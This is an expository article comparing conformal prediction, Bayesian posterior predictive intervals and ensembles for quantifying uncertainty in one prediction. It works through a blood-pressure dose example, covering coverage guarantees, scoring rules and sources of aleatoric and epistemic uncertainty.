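# Uncertainty in a single prediction: conformal, Bayesian and ensemble methods compared

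## What can be uncertain about a single prediction

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how wrong a prediction may be. Software might estimate the risk that a tumour is malignant, or a formula might predict how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A doctor then has to act on one number about one person. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the patient will care much more about how reliable the result is in her own case than about how reliable the test is on average.

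Three approaches to the problem are widely used. Conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a guaranteed average rate. Bayesian inference gives a probability distribution over outcomes, averaged over the models that remain plausible. An ensemble shows how much several trained models disagree. A prediction can be uncertain for several unrelated reasons, and the three approaches do not all capture the same ones. Their intervals are therefore not competing estimates of one quantity, even when they surround the same point prediction.

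### The dose example and the basic terms

Suppose twenty patients take a blood-pressure drug at various doses, and a doctor records how far each patient's pressure falls. The doses have mean 5, and their squared deviations from that mean sum to 80, so a typical patient's dose lies about 2 units from the mean. The fall is linear in dose:

fall = a + b × dose + noise

The noise varies from patient to patient around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The doctor has to estimate a and b from the twenty records. Nineteen more patients from the same population also take the drug, and the doctor keeps their records separate from the first twenty.

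Then two new patients arrive. Patient A gets dose 5, the centre of the earlier doses. Patient B gets dose 15, more than any of the twenty earlier patients took. One patient at dose 15 would add 100 to the sum of squared distances from the centre, but the sum for all twenty is only 80.

The dose is the feature, x, and the fall is the outcome, y. A predictor is a rule that turns features into a predicted outcome, in this case the fitted line. The twenty patients form the training set, the labelled cases the doctor uses to fit the predictor. The nineteen form the calibration set, the labelled cases the doctor keeps out of the fitting and uses afterwards to measure how far the predictions are from the actual outcomes. A new case is one whose features the doctor knows but whose outcome nobody knows yet.

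A prediction interval is a range of outcomes meant to contain the true outcome for one case. When the outcomes are categories, such as diagnoses, the range becomes a list of labels, and the term "prediction set" covers both. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true outcome. The user chooses the target coverage, written 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%.

Conformal prediction also relies on exchangeability, which *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) treats as the method's basic model. Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but so do some dependent ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no outcomes. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) have 1/8 each. The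 two outcomes tend to differ, so they are not independent, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the clinic, exchangeability means that the new patient is no more likely than any of the nineteen to have the highest dose or the largest prediction error. This is easy to accept for patient A, but for patient B it depends on why B received dose 15. B may be a rare member of the same population if it includes a few patients on that dose. But if the doctor reserves dose 15 for people who did not respond to lower doses, B comes from a different population and the assumption fails.

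### Two meanings of 90%

The definition of coverage leaves open what the probability averages over. Write C(x) for the prediction set at features x. Marginal coverage is the requirement

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

where X and Y are the features and outcome of the new case. Both are random here, as are the data behind C, so the average runs over all the patients who might walk in. Conditional coverage holds the features fixed:

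P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who tells each patient what fall in blood pressure to expect, say 10–15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, these statements could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for everyone else. If the under-25s make up 4% of patients, 99% coverage among the rest gives 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95%, overall. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, but no method that gives intervals of finite length can guarantee it for every distribution.

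### Five sources of uncertainty

The most familiar source of uncertainty is noise in the outcome. Two patients with identical records, both on dose 5, can have outcomes that differ by several mmHg. Even a doctor who knew a and b exactly would make prediction errors with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg.

In practice, nobody knows a and b, and a different twenty patients would have produced a slightly different line. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much risk estimates for ovarian tumours vary when the parameters are estimated from few data. They drew 100 training samples of 400 patients each from a large synthetic dataset modelled on real hospital records, fitted the same kind of regression model to each sample, and used each model to estimate the risk of malignancy for 100 held-out real patients. On average,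 the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 patients per sample, the span shrank to 0.04.

In the dose example, this source of uncertainty affects the two patients very differently. The least-squares line always passes through the point of average dose and average fall, so an error of 0.5 in the slope does not change the prediction at dose 5, the average dose, but moves the prediction at dose 15 by 5 mmHg.

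More patients do not help if the model family is wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the simple example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, where even the best possible line cannot match the curve. In the dose example the relation is linear, but the doctor cannot check this at dose 15, where there are no data. A drug whose effect levels off at high doses could look just as linear around dose 5.

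Researchers disagree about how much this matters for modern methods. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that one can safely assume a very flexible family, such as deep neural networks, contains something close to the truth. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, object that this presupposes a complete set of relevant features, measured without error. Both can be right, since a flexible network may come close to the best prediction that the recorded features allow and still predict poorly because an important feature is missing.

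Sometimes the data don't determine which model to use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. Even two runs that differ only in the random seed can produce such predictors, which may behave quite differently in use.

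In the ovarian study, Barreñada and colleagues varied the modelling choices in 33 ways, the definitions and handling of the data in 6, and the hospital that supplied the training data in 3. This gave 594 scenarios and, with 100 samples for each, 59,400 models. On average, the models ranked malignant tumours above benign ones about as well as before. But for a single patient, the middle 95% of the risk estimates now spanned 0.39 on average and 0.99 in the worst case, even with 10,000 training patients per model. If a doctor recommends surgery at an estimated risk of 0.1 or more, then for the average patient, 12% of the models trained on 400 patients would contradict the majority's recommendation, as would 11% of those trained on 10,000. A larger training sample hardly reduces the spread, some of which comes from differences between hospitals and measurements rather than from the choice of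 model.

Finally, the population may change. D'Amour and colleagues describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they judged cancerous. When a clinic uses the network to help make the diagnosis, nobody has drawn the ink yet. Such changes are hard to quantify. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare them to a problem in estimating a coin's bias. A run of tosses gives a good confidence interval, but not if somebody may swap the coin before the next toss.

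A standard formula ties part of this list together. Let ŷ be the prediction at features x. Gruber and colleagues write the expected squared error there as

E(Y − ŷ)² = Var(Y | x) + Var(ŷ) + bias(ŷ)²

The first term is the noise. The second is how much the prediction varies from one training set to another, and the third reflects how far the model family's average prediction is from the truth. The formula has no term for a change of population because it assumes that the training data and the new case come from the same population. It includes disagreement among equally good models only to the extent that the analyst also treats the choice of model as random.

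### Two labels for five sources

Researchers usually divide these sources into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the outcome that remains when the features are known, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data or knowledge can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) classifies everything except the noise as epistemic, but the remedies it lists differ considerably. The table follows this scheme but gives equally good models their own row.

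| Source | Usual label | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome | Aleatoric | Nothing, as long as the features stay the same |
| Parameters estimated from few data | Epistemic | More cases from the same population |
| Wrong model family | Epistemic, though some disagree | A richer family or better assumptions |
| Several equally good models | Epistemic | Data or knowledge that tells the models apart |
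| Change in the population | Epistemic | Data from the new population, or recalibration |

The top row is not fixed, because what counts as noise depends on what someone has measured. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coin flip. It is pure chance to an onlooker, but to someone who measures the throw it is a problem in mechanics, and the remaining uncertainty is about the physics. In the clinic, suppose that half the patients eat little salt and respond 3 mmHg more than the line predicts, while the other half respond 3 mmHg less. Salt then accounts for 9 of the noise variance of 16, and everything else for the other 7, so a doctor who recorded salt intake could reduce the standard deviation from 4 to about 2.6 mmHg. The larger model would need more data, because it has more to estimate. Haußmann and colleagues do allow one firm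 exception, since in standard quantum mechanics no extra measurement predicts when an atom will decay.

Researchers disagree about whether error from using the wrong model family is aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that counts as aleatoric any error the best model in the chosen family would still make with infinite data, such as the misfit of a straight line to a curve. Another school calls that misfit epistemic because the analyst could choose a curve instead. The label matters because people who consider an error aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, are unlikely to spend money on reducing it.

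*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. In it, features take only the values 0 and 1, and all the training data are at 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. More data at 0 give no information about the hidden bit, so they never reduce the uncertainty about the outcome at 1, but a single observation at 1 removes it completely. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because anyone who knew the bit would know the outcome. It also doesn't fit the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove.

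Young concludes that one cannot call an uncertainty reducible without saying which data one can collect. In a less extreme example, where a small share of the training data fell at 1, the uncertainty would eventually vanish, but the number of cases needed would be inversely proportional to that share. Similarly, for patient B, more patients near dose 5 would sharpen the estimate of the slope, but a few patients treated at dose 15 would be much better evidence of whether the line still holds there.

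Researchers who agree that uncertainty is epistemic may still disagree about how much there is. Kirchhof and colleagues give an example in which the data have ruled out every model but two, one of which gives an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many remain. A third group of researchers measures it by how far the case lies from the training data, which the example does not specify. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the confusion to the field having only two words for more than two quantities of interest. For a single prediction, it is usually safer to name the source of the uncertainty than to rely on either word.

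### What each method is for

The three methods also differ in what they return. The paper *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that implements all three. It separates methods that represent uncertainty about the right model, including Bayesian inference and ensembles, from conformal prediction, which returns a set of outcomes and can be applied to any predictor.

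For a patient such as B, conformal prediction gives the doctor a range of falls to state, designed so that ranges made this way contain the true fall for at least 90% of the patients who might arrive. Bayesian methods give the probability of each possible fall for this patient, given the data and what the doctor assumed before seeing them. An ensemble shows how much the predictions for this patient differ among several models that the doctor could equally well have trained.

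## The conformal position: guaranteed coverage without trusting the model

The textbook error margin for the doctor's line is correct if the relation between dose and fall is linear and the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread at every dose. If either assumption is false, the margin may be wrong, and the doctor might not notice. Conformal prediction gives a margin that does not depend on such assumptions.

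In *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who originated the method, state that a 95% conformal set is valid for exchangeable data whatever the distribution of the cases and whatever measure the analyst uses to judge how badly an outcome fits. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that this is true even if the model fits the data extremely poorly and the sample is small. Many statistical guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they become true only as the sample grows without limit, but the conformal guarantee is true even with nineteen patients.

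Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, stress that the conformal step adds a measure of uncertainty to a user's model that already works reasonably well. Shafer and Vovk describe this as a two-stage strategy and credit the general advice to the statistician John Tukey, among others. The analyst first secures coverage under a weak assumption, then uses stronger assumptions to make the sets small. If the stronger assumptions are false, the sets may be larger than necessary, but the coverage still holds.

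According to the historical notes of Angelopoulos and colleagues, Alexander Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of the method in 1998. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, which is now more common in practice. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject in 2005. Most statisticians and machine learning researchers took up the method only later. Emmanuel Candès, Rina Foygel Barber, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates are among those who have since developed the theory.

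### Split conformal prediction

The split version has four steps.

1. Fit a predictor to the training set. The doctor fits a straight line to the first twenty patients and then leaves it alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the case x, and compute it for each of the n calibration cases. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − ŷ(x)|, where ŷ(x) is the prediction.
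3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest. The brackets mean "round up". Call this score q.
4. For a new case with features x, return every outcome y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

With nineteen calibration patients and α = 0.1, the third step gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the doctor uses the 18th smallest error. If the three largest errors are 6.2, 6.9 and 8.4 mmHg, the 18th smallest is 6.9, so q is 6.9. If the line predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for patient A and 32 for patient B, the intervals run from 5.1 to 18.9 and from 25.1 to 38.9. Both patients get ±6.9, although B's dose is far outside the training data, because the absolute error depends on the dose only through the prediction.

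The doctor can't use the errors on the first twenty patients instead. The line was chosen to fit those patients, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than on new patients. The problem is worse with a very flexible model. A curve that passed through all twenty points would have no training error, so the interval would have no width.

The rounding in the third step also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. With eight patients and a 90% target, the doctor would need the 9th smallest of eight errors. That error doesn't exist and is treated as infinite by convention, so the method returns every possible outcome. Nine patients are enough for 90%, nineteen for 95% and ninety-nine for 99%.

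### Why the coverage holds

In the proof, the fitted line is fixed, and the same rule gives a score to each of twenty people, the nineteen calibration patients and the new one. The new patient's score is unknown until the outcome occurs, but it still has a probability distribution.

If the twenty patients are exchangeable, so are their twenty scores. Provided there are no ties, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest error) to 20 (the largest).

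The interval contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other nineteen, which puts it among the 18 smallest of all twenty. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

For any n, let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If k is at most n and there are no ties, the same argument gives

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) = k / (n + 1)

which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With twenty calibration patients instead of nineteen, for example, coverage would be 19/21, or about 90.5%. Ties can only raise it. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the upper bound to mean that the intervals are no wider than they need to be to make up for the errors of the particular model.

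The argument requires exchangeability, but not a linear relationship or normally distributed errors. It also requires the scoring rule to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration errors, a condition that is easier to violate than it may seem. Suppose the doctor fits two formulas, compares them on the nineteen calibration patients, keeps the one with smaller errors and then uses those same errors to set the interval. The chosen formula may look good partly because it happened to suit those nineteen people, so the new patient's error is no longer comparable with theirs. In this case, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, the guarantee no longer applies.

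### Coverage with one calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new patients. But the doctor has only one calibration set and will use the same ±6.9 for every new patient. If the nineteen patients' errors had been unusually small, the margin would have been too narrow. For instance, if the 18th smallest error had been 5.5, the intervals would contain only about 83% of future outcomes, even with a perfectly estimated line and normally distributed noise.

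There is an exact formula for this variation when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage is the share of the population whose error is below the 18th smallest calibration error. Now replace each calibration error by its percentile in the population. Whatever the distribution of the errors, these percentiles behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Coverage therefore varies like the 18th smallest of nineteen uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the general form is

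coverage ~ Beta( (1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1) )

For the clinic, this distribution is Beta(18, 2), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation √(0.9 × 0.1 / 21), or about 0.065. The doctor has a 42% chance of getting coverage below 90% and an 8% chance of getting coverage below 80%.

With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation of coverage would be just under 0.01. A doctor who can't get more patients can be more cautious and use the largest of the nineteen errors instead of the 18th smallest. This raises average coverage to 95% and lowers the chance that coverage falls below 90% from 42% to about 14%. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that split conformal methods come near the desired coverage with high probability for the calibration set in hand.

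So the 90% guarantee holds at any sample size, but with a small sample the doctor knows less about the coverage of the particular intervals this clinic will use.

### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses nineteen of the doctor's thirty-nine patients only to measure errors. The line would be better if the doctor could fit it to all thirty-nine. Full conformal prediction, the older version, uses every patient both to fit the line and to measure errors.

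The obstacle is the one described above, that a model's errors on its own training cases are too small to compare with its error on a new case. The full version removes the difference by including the new patient in the fit as well. The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the doctor has to try every possible value:

1. Take a candidate outcome y and add the new patient to the data as if y had occurred.
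2. Refit the line to all forty records.
3. Compute all forty scores with the refitted line.
4. Keep y if the new patient's score is no larger than the 36th smallest of the forty, since 0.9 × 40 = 36.

The prediction set contains every candidate the doctor keeps. One candidate is the true outcome, and for that candidate the forty records are exchangeable. If the fitting procedure ignores the order of the records, the forty scores are exchangeable too, and the new record's score is among the 36 smallest with probability at least 36/40. The other candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

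Refitting widens patient B's interval because a single patient at dose 15 pulls strongly on the line. If the calibration patients' doses are spread like those of the first twenty, the refitted line at dose 15 moves about 40% of the way towards whatever outcome the doctor tries. B's error therefore looks smaller than it would with an independent line, and more candidates pass the test. With the noise in this example, B's interval would typically be around ±11 mmHg, compared with about ±6.6 for A. The split version gives equal widths because of how it uses the absolute error, and other conformal methods can give different widths.

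The main drawback of full conformal prediction is computation, because the model must be refitted for every candidate outcome. Least squares has shortcuts that avoid this, but retraining a large neural network that many times is usually impractical. Split conformal prediction needs only one fit. It is the special case of the full method in which the score ignores the data added in the first step.

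Another, less obvious drawback of the full method is that its coverage can depend heavily on the dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the dataset is one on which the method misses essentially every future outcome. Coverage averaged over datasets is still 1 − α, so the usual guarantee holds. They designed the score to fail this way and expect many of the scores used in practice to behave much better, but it shows that the Beta distribution of the split version's coverage does not carry over automatically to the full method.

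Shafer and Vovk apply the full method in an online setting, where the doctor learns each patient's outcome and adds it to the data before predicting the next patient's. The errors are independent even though successive predictions rely on heavily overlapping data, and in a long series of 95% predictions about 95% will be right. Shafer and Vovk regard this as the most novel and valuable feature of the method.

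### Conformal p-values

The same procedure can be written as a series of hypothesis tests. For a candidate outcome y, the conformal p-value is the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new case's own:

p(y) = ( 1 + number of cases i with Sᵢ ≥ S_new(y) ) / (n + 1)

Here Sᵢ is the score of the i-th earlier case, and S_new(y) is the score the new case would have if its outcome were y. The prediction set contains every y with p(y) > α.

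In the split version, a fall of 20 mmHg for patient A would be 8 more than the line predicts. Only one calibration error, 8.4, is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is not above 0.1, so 20 is outside the set. A fall of 18 would mean an error of 6. Three calibration errors are larger than that, so the p-value is 4/20 and 18 is in the set.

The p-value of 4/20 measures how unusual A would look among the other patients if A's pressure fell by 18 mmHg. It does not mean that a fall of 18 has a 20% probability. The predicted fall of 12 alone has a p-value of 1, so the p-values of all the candidates add up to more than 1 and cannot be the probabilities of competing outcomes. Obtaining those probabilities requires further assumptions.

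Researchers often describe the test as one of whether the new outcome equals y. Tibshirani and colleagues prefer to treat it as a test of whether all n + 1 cases, with y filled in, are exchangeable. This lets them apply classical results about hypothesis tests directly. One consequence is that any rule with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data must be a conformal method for some score. Anyone who wants this guarantee therefore has to use a conformal method, though they can choose the score.

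The same approach explains why the fitting procedure should ignore the order of the records. Tibshirani and colleagues show that coverage is possible without this condition, but the doctor would have to compare the data with every possible reordering of it. Forty patients can be ordered in 40! ways, a number with 48 digits. If the procedure ignores order, comparing forty scores is enough.

### Choosing a score

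Every score gives the coverage guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in implementing the method. The score determines the shape of the prediction sets and, together with the quality of the model, their size.

The absolute error gives everyone the same margin in the split version. This is a poor choice if some outcomes are noisier than others. The usual remedy is to divide the error by an estimate of its typical size for cases with those features:

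s(x, y) = |y − ŷ(x)| / σ̂(x)

Suppose that, unlike in the original example, responses vary more at high doses, and the doctor estimates a standard deviation of 4 mmHg at dose 5 and 8 mmHg at dose 15. Each score is now the prediction error divided by the estimated standard deviation at that dose. If the 18th smallest score is 1.7, the interval is ±6.8 mmHg for patient A, at dose 5, and ±13.6 mmHg for patient B, at dose 15. No earlier patient took dose 15, so the doctor extrapolated the estimate of 8. If it is wrong, average coverage still holds, but B's interval may be far too wide or too narrow. The scale σ̂(x) can also come from a Bayesian model or an ensemble.

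Conformalized quantile regression does not require the interval to be symmetric around a prediction. The doctor uses the training data to estimate two curves. At each dose, 5% of patients should have a fall below the lower curve, lo(x), and 95% should have one below the upper curve, hi(x). With perfect curves, the band between them would contain 90% of outcomes at every dose. Real curves are imperfect, so the calibration step corrects them with the score

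s(x, y) = max( lo(x) − y, y − hi(x) )

This is the distance from the outcome to the nearer edge of the band, positive outside the band and negative inside it. The final interval runs from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q. If the band for patient A runs from 6 to 18 and q is 0.9, the interval is 5.1 to 18.9. A negative q means the band was too wide, and the correction narrows it.

When the labels are categories, the model usually estimates a probability for each one. Suppose a classifier gives a skin lesion a probability of 0.70 of being a harmless mole, 0.22 of being melanoma and 0.08 of being something else. The simplest score is the negative of a label's estimated probability, so the prediction set keeps every label whose probability is high enough. If calibration puts the probability cut-off at 0.15, the set contains harmless mole and melanoma.

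This score can produce an empty set in difficult cases, just when the doctor would expect a long list. If the classifier gives ten diagnoses a probability of 0.10 each, for example, none reaches the cut-off. An alternative is to rank the labels from most to least probable and score each by adding its probability to those of the labels above it. For the lesion, the totals are 0.70, 0.92 and 1.00. If calibration puts the limit at 0.95, the set again contains the mole and melanoma, but with ten equally probable diagnoses it would contain nine. If the first label alone exceeds the limit, one can keep it anyway, since an extra label never lowers coverage. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) presents a method meant to adapt in this general way, with guaranteed marginal coverage and a sensible approximation to conditional coverage.

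Shafer and Vovk acknowledge that when there are two possible labels, a valid 95% method will sometimes return both, which is certain to be right, and sometimes neither, which is certain to be wrong. One could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that the set will contain the true label before seeing any data, but not after seeing that the set is empty. They conclude that confidence is a weaker claim than probability, and that the 95% describes the procedure, not any single set. They still think it useful to know that 95% of one's predictions are correct.

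Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data, scoring each outcome by the inverse of its true probability density given the features produces the smallest sets on average. Improbable outcomes then have high scores and are excluded first. In the original dose example, where the noise is normal with the same spread at every dose, this score ranks outcomes by their distance from the true line. The absolute error is therefore close to the best possible score if the fitted line is close to the true one. In general, nobody knows the density, and estimating it is a modelling problem.

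### The all-or-nothing rule

A method can guarantee coverage without being useful. A rule that ignores the patient, returning every possible outcome 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%, has 90% coverage for any distribution. It even has 90% conditional coverage for every patient, which conformal prediction can't guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a version of this rule as a baseline, with infinite and empty sets alternating in a fixed cycle, and describes it as perfectly valid but practically useless.

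Conformal prediction does not protect against this by itself. Suppose the doctor draws a random number for each patient and uses it as the score for every possible outcome. The new patient's number is among the 18 smallest of the twenty with probability 90%. If it is, the prediction set contains every outcome, and otherwise the set is empty. The set therefore still contains the true outcome with probability 90%, because the coverage proof does not require the score to be informative.

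In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) reports a related complaint by the computer scientist Ben Recht that research on the method is fixated on guarantees, which always concern coverage and never the width of the interval. She agrees with the limitation but thinks the usefulness of the sets depends on the decision and on what people would use instead. For example, a doctor who sees a short list of diagnoses may consider one that a single best guess would have left out.

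The objection is right about what coverage can prove, but it gives little reason to abandon coverage. It supports requiring coverage first, then comparing the methods that meet the requirement on another criterion. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) does this formally, comparing only sets with the required coverage and ranking them by expected length. Shafer and Vovk's distinction between validity and efficiency has the same purpose.

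On that second test, the model matters a great deal. Suppose the true slope in the dose example is 2 mmHg per unit of dose. A doctor who ignored the dose and predicted the average fall for everybody would typically need a margin of about ±9.5 mmHg for 90% coverage. The fitted line reduces this to about ±6.9. If the doctor also recorded salt intake, as in the earlier version of the example, the margin would be a little under ±5. All three margins provide the same 90% coverage, but the narrowest is much more useful to a patient.

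Commenting on another of Hullman's posts, *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Angelopoulos suggests viewing the guarantee as an "insurance policy" on top of a method that already captures much of the uncertainty. He writes that if the model is badly misspecified and carries no information about which cases are harder to predict, the average guarantee is essentially all one can hope for.

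## The Bayesian position: averaging over every model still plausible

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the patients who might arrive. Patient B, at dose 15, may instead want to know how probable each outcome is for her, given the records the doctor has. Bayesian inference gives these probabilities but requires the doctor to make more assumptions.

A prior gives each candidate model a probability before the data come in, and a likelihood gives the probability of the data under each model. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each model and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

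Suppose the doctor is considering just two lines and thinks them equally plausible. One patient's pressure falls by 17 mmHg, where the steeper line predicts a fall of 18 and the shallower one 14. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 4, this outcome is about 1.28 times as probable under the steeper line, whose probability rises from 50% to 56%. Evidence this strong from each of twenty patients would make the odds about 148 to 1 in favour of the steeper line. The shallower line would still have a small probability, and the prediction for the next patient would include it with that weight.

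### The posterior predictive distribution

In the dose example there are infinitely many candidate lines, each with its own intercept a and slope b. Write θ for this pair and D for the twenty training records. The distribution of a new patient's outcome is

p( y | x, D ) = ∫ p( y | x, θ ) p( θ | D ) dθ

Here p(θ | D) is the posterior density of the line θ, and p(y | x, θ) is the distribution of outcomes at dose x if that line is the true one. The integral averages the outcome distributions of all the lines, weighting each by its posterior density. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this operation Bayesian model averaging. The doctor could also approximate the integral by drawing a line from the posterior, drawing an outcome from that line's distribution, recording it, and repeating the process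 a few thousand times.

Suppose the doctor uses a flat prior, which treats all intercepts and slopes alike, and knows that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. The integral then has an exact solution. The new outcome is normally distributed around the least-squares prediction, with variance

16 × ( 1 + 1/20 + (x − 5)²/80 )

The 1 stands for the new patient's own noise, the 1/20 for uncertainty about the height of the line at the average dose, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The variance is 16.8 for patient A, at dose 5, and 36.8 for patient B. The middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the 90% credible intervals are ±6.7 mmHg for A and ±10.0 for B. With the same predictions as before, they run from 5.3 to 18.7 for A and from 22.0 to 42.0 for B. The split conformal method with the absolute error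 gave both patients ±6.9.

The doctor can also use the whole distribution, which is much of the method's appeal. Suppose a fall of more than 40 mmHg would be dangerous for B. Under the distribution, the probability of such a fall is about 9%. If the doctor considers a dangerous fall 20 times as bad as withholding the dose, the dose is worth giving only when that probability is below 5%, so B should not get it. A doctor who used only the single best line would have calculated a probability of about 2% and prescribed the dose. The conformal interval, 25.1 to 38.9, gives no probability for a fall above 40.

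*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* bases its account of uncertainty on decisions of this kind. A decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss, and that expected loss is the measure of uncertainty. If the loss is the squared error of a point prediction, this measure is the variance. Someone with a different decision to make may need a different measure. The paper also warns that the chosen action is optimal only under the decision-maker's beliefs, which may not match reality.

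Some Bayesians think the comparison with conformal prediction undervalues their method. The blog post *Will Conformal Predictions Replace Bayesian Inference?* calls predictive uncertainty a red herring. Its author values the Bayesian framework for comparing models and designing them in a principled way, and expects averaging over the posterior to make the predictions themselves more accurate if the model is sound.

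### Noise and disagreement between lines

The law of total variance divides the predictive variance into two parts:

Var( Y | x, D ) = E[ Var( Y | x, θ ) | D ] + Var( E[ Y | x, θ ] | D )

The first term on the right is the noise variance, averaged over the posterior. The second is the variance of the different lines' predictions for this patient. Researchers usually call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

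The terms are 16 and 0.8 for patient A and 16 and 20.8 for patient B, so more than half of B's variance comes from not knowing the line. If the doctor had four times as many training patients with the same spread of doses, the first term would stay at 16, but the second would shrink to 0.2 for A and 5.2 for B, and B's interval would narrow from ±10.0 to ±7.6.

So the posterior explicitly represents ignorance about the line for each patient. But it covers only models the doctor has considered, so neither term accounts for the possibility that the relation is not a line.

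### Coverage and credibility

Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, set the two probability statements side by side. In the notation used here, they are

coverage: P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 90%, whatever the true distribution

credibility: P( Y ∈ C(x) | x, D ) = 90%, according to the model and the prior

Coverage is defined over imagined repetitions of the entire study with new patients, so the interval varies between repetitions. Credibility is calculated with the records and B's dose fixed, so the interval stays at 22.0 to 42.0 and only the true line and B's outcome are unknown. Unlike a conformal set, a credible interval can't be empty.

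Both statements can be true of the same interval. In the dose example, if the assumptions about the noise are correct, the prediction error at dose x has exactly the variance given above, whatever the true line is. So over repeated studies, the credible intervals would contain the outcome 90% of the time at each dose separately. This is conditional coverage, and the doctor gets it by assuming a line with normal noise of known size.

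In general, the agreement is weaker. If the prior favours some lines over others, coverage is 90% on average over true lines drawn from that prior, but can be higher or lower for any particular line. Deliu and Liseo report the criticism that Bayesian intervals can easily contain the truth too often or too rarely unless the model is correct, which analysts can rarely ensure. They think that giving a probability interpretation to intervals without valid coverage misrepresents them, and note that clinical trials under the US Food and Drug Administration need explicit control of error rates even when the design is Bayesian. A Bayesian can fairly reply that nothing is misrepresented, because the 90% is openly conditional on stated assumptions, but the interval can still be misleading for the patient if those assumptions are false.

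### When the assumptions are false

If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 mmHg instead of the assumed 4, Patient A's interval is still ±6.7, because the formula uses the assumed value. The actual prediction error has a standard deviation of about 6.1, so the 90% interval contains about 73% of outcomes. The coverage for Patient B is the same. A conformal interval would have widened automatically, because the calibration errors would have been larger.

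The doctor can easily avoid this particular mistake by treating the noise level as one more unknown, with a vague prior, and estimating it from the data. If the estimate were 4, the intervals would be a little wider than before, ±7.1 and ±10.5, to allow for error in the estimate. If the noise were really 6, the estimate would usually be near 6. Coverage would return to 90% for normal noise of any constant size, but the intervals could still be wrong if the noise varied with the dose.

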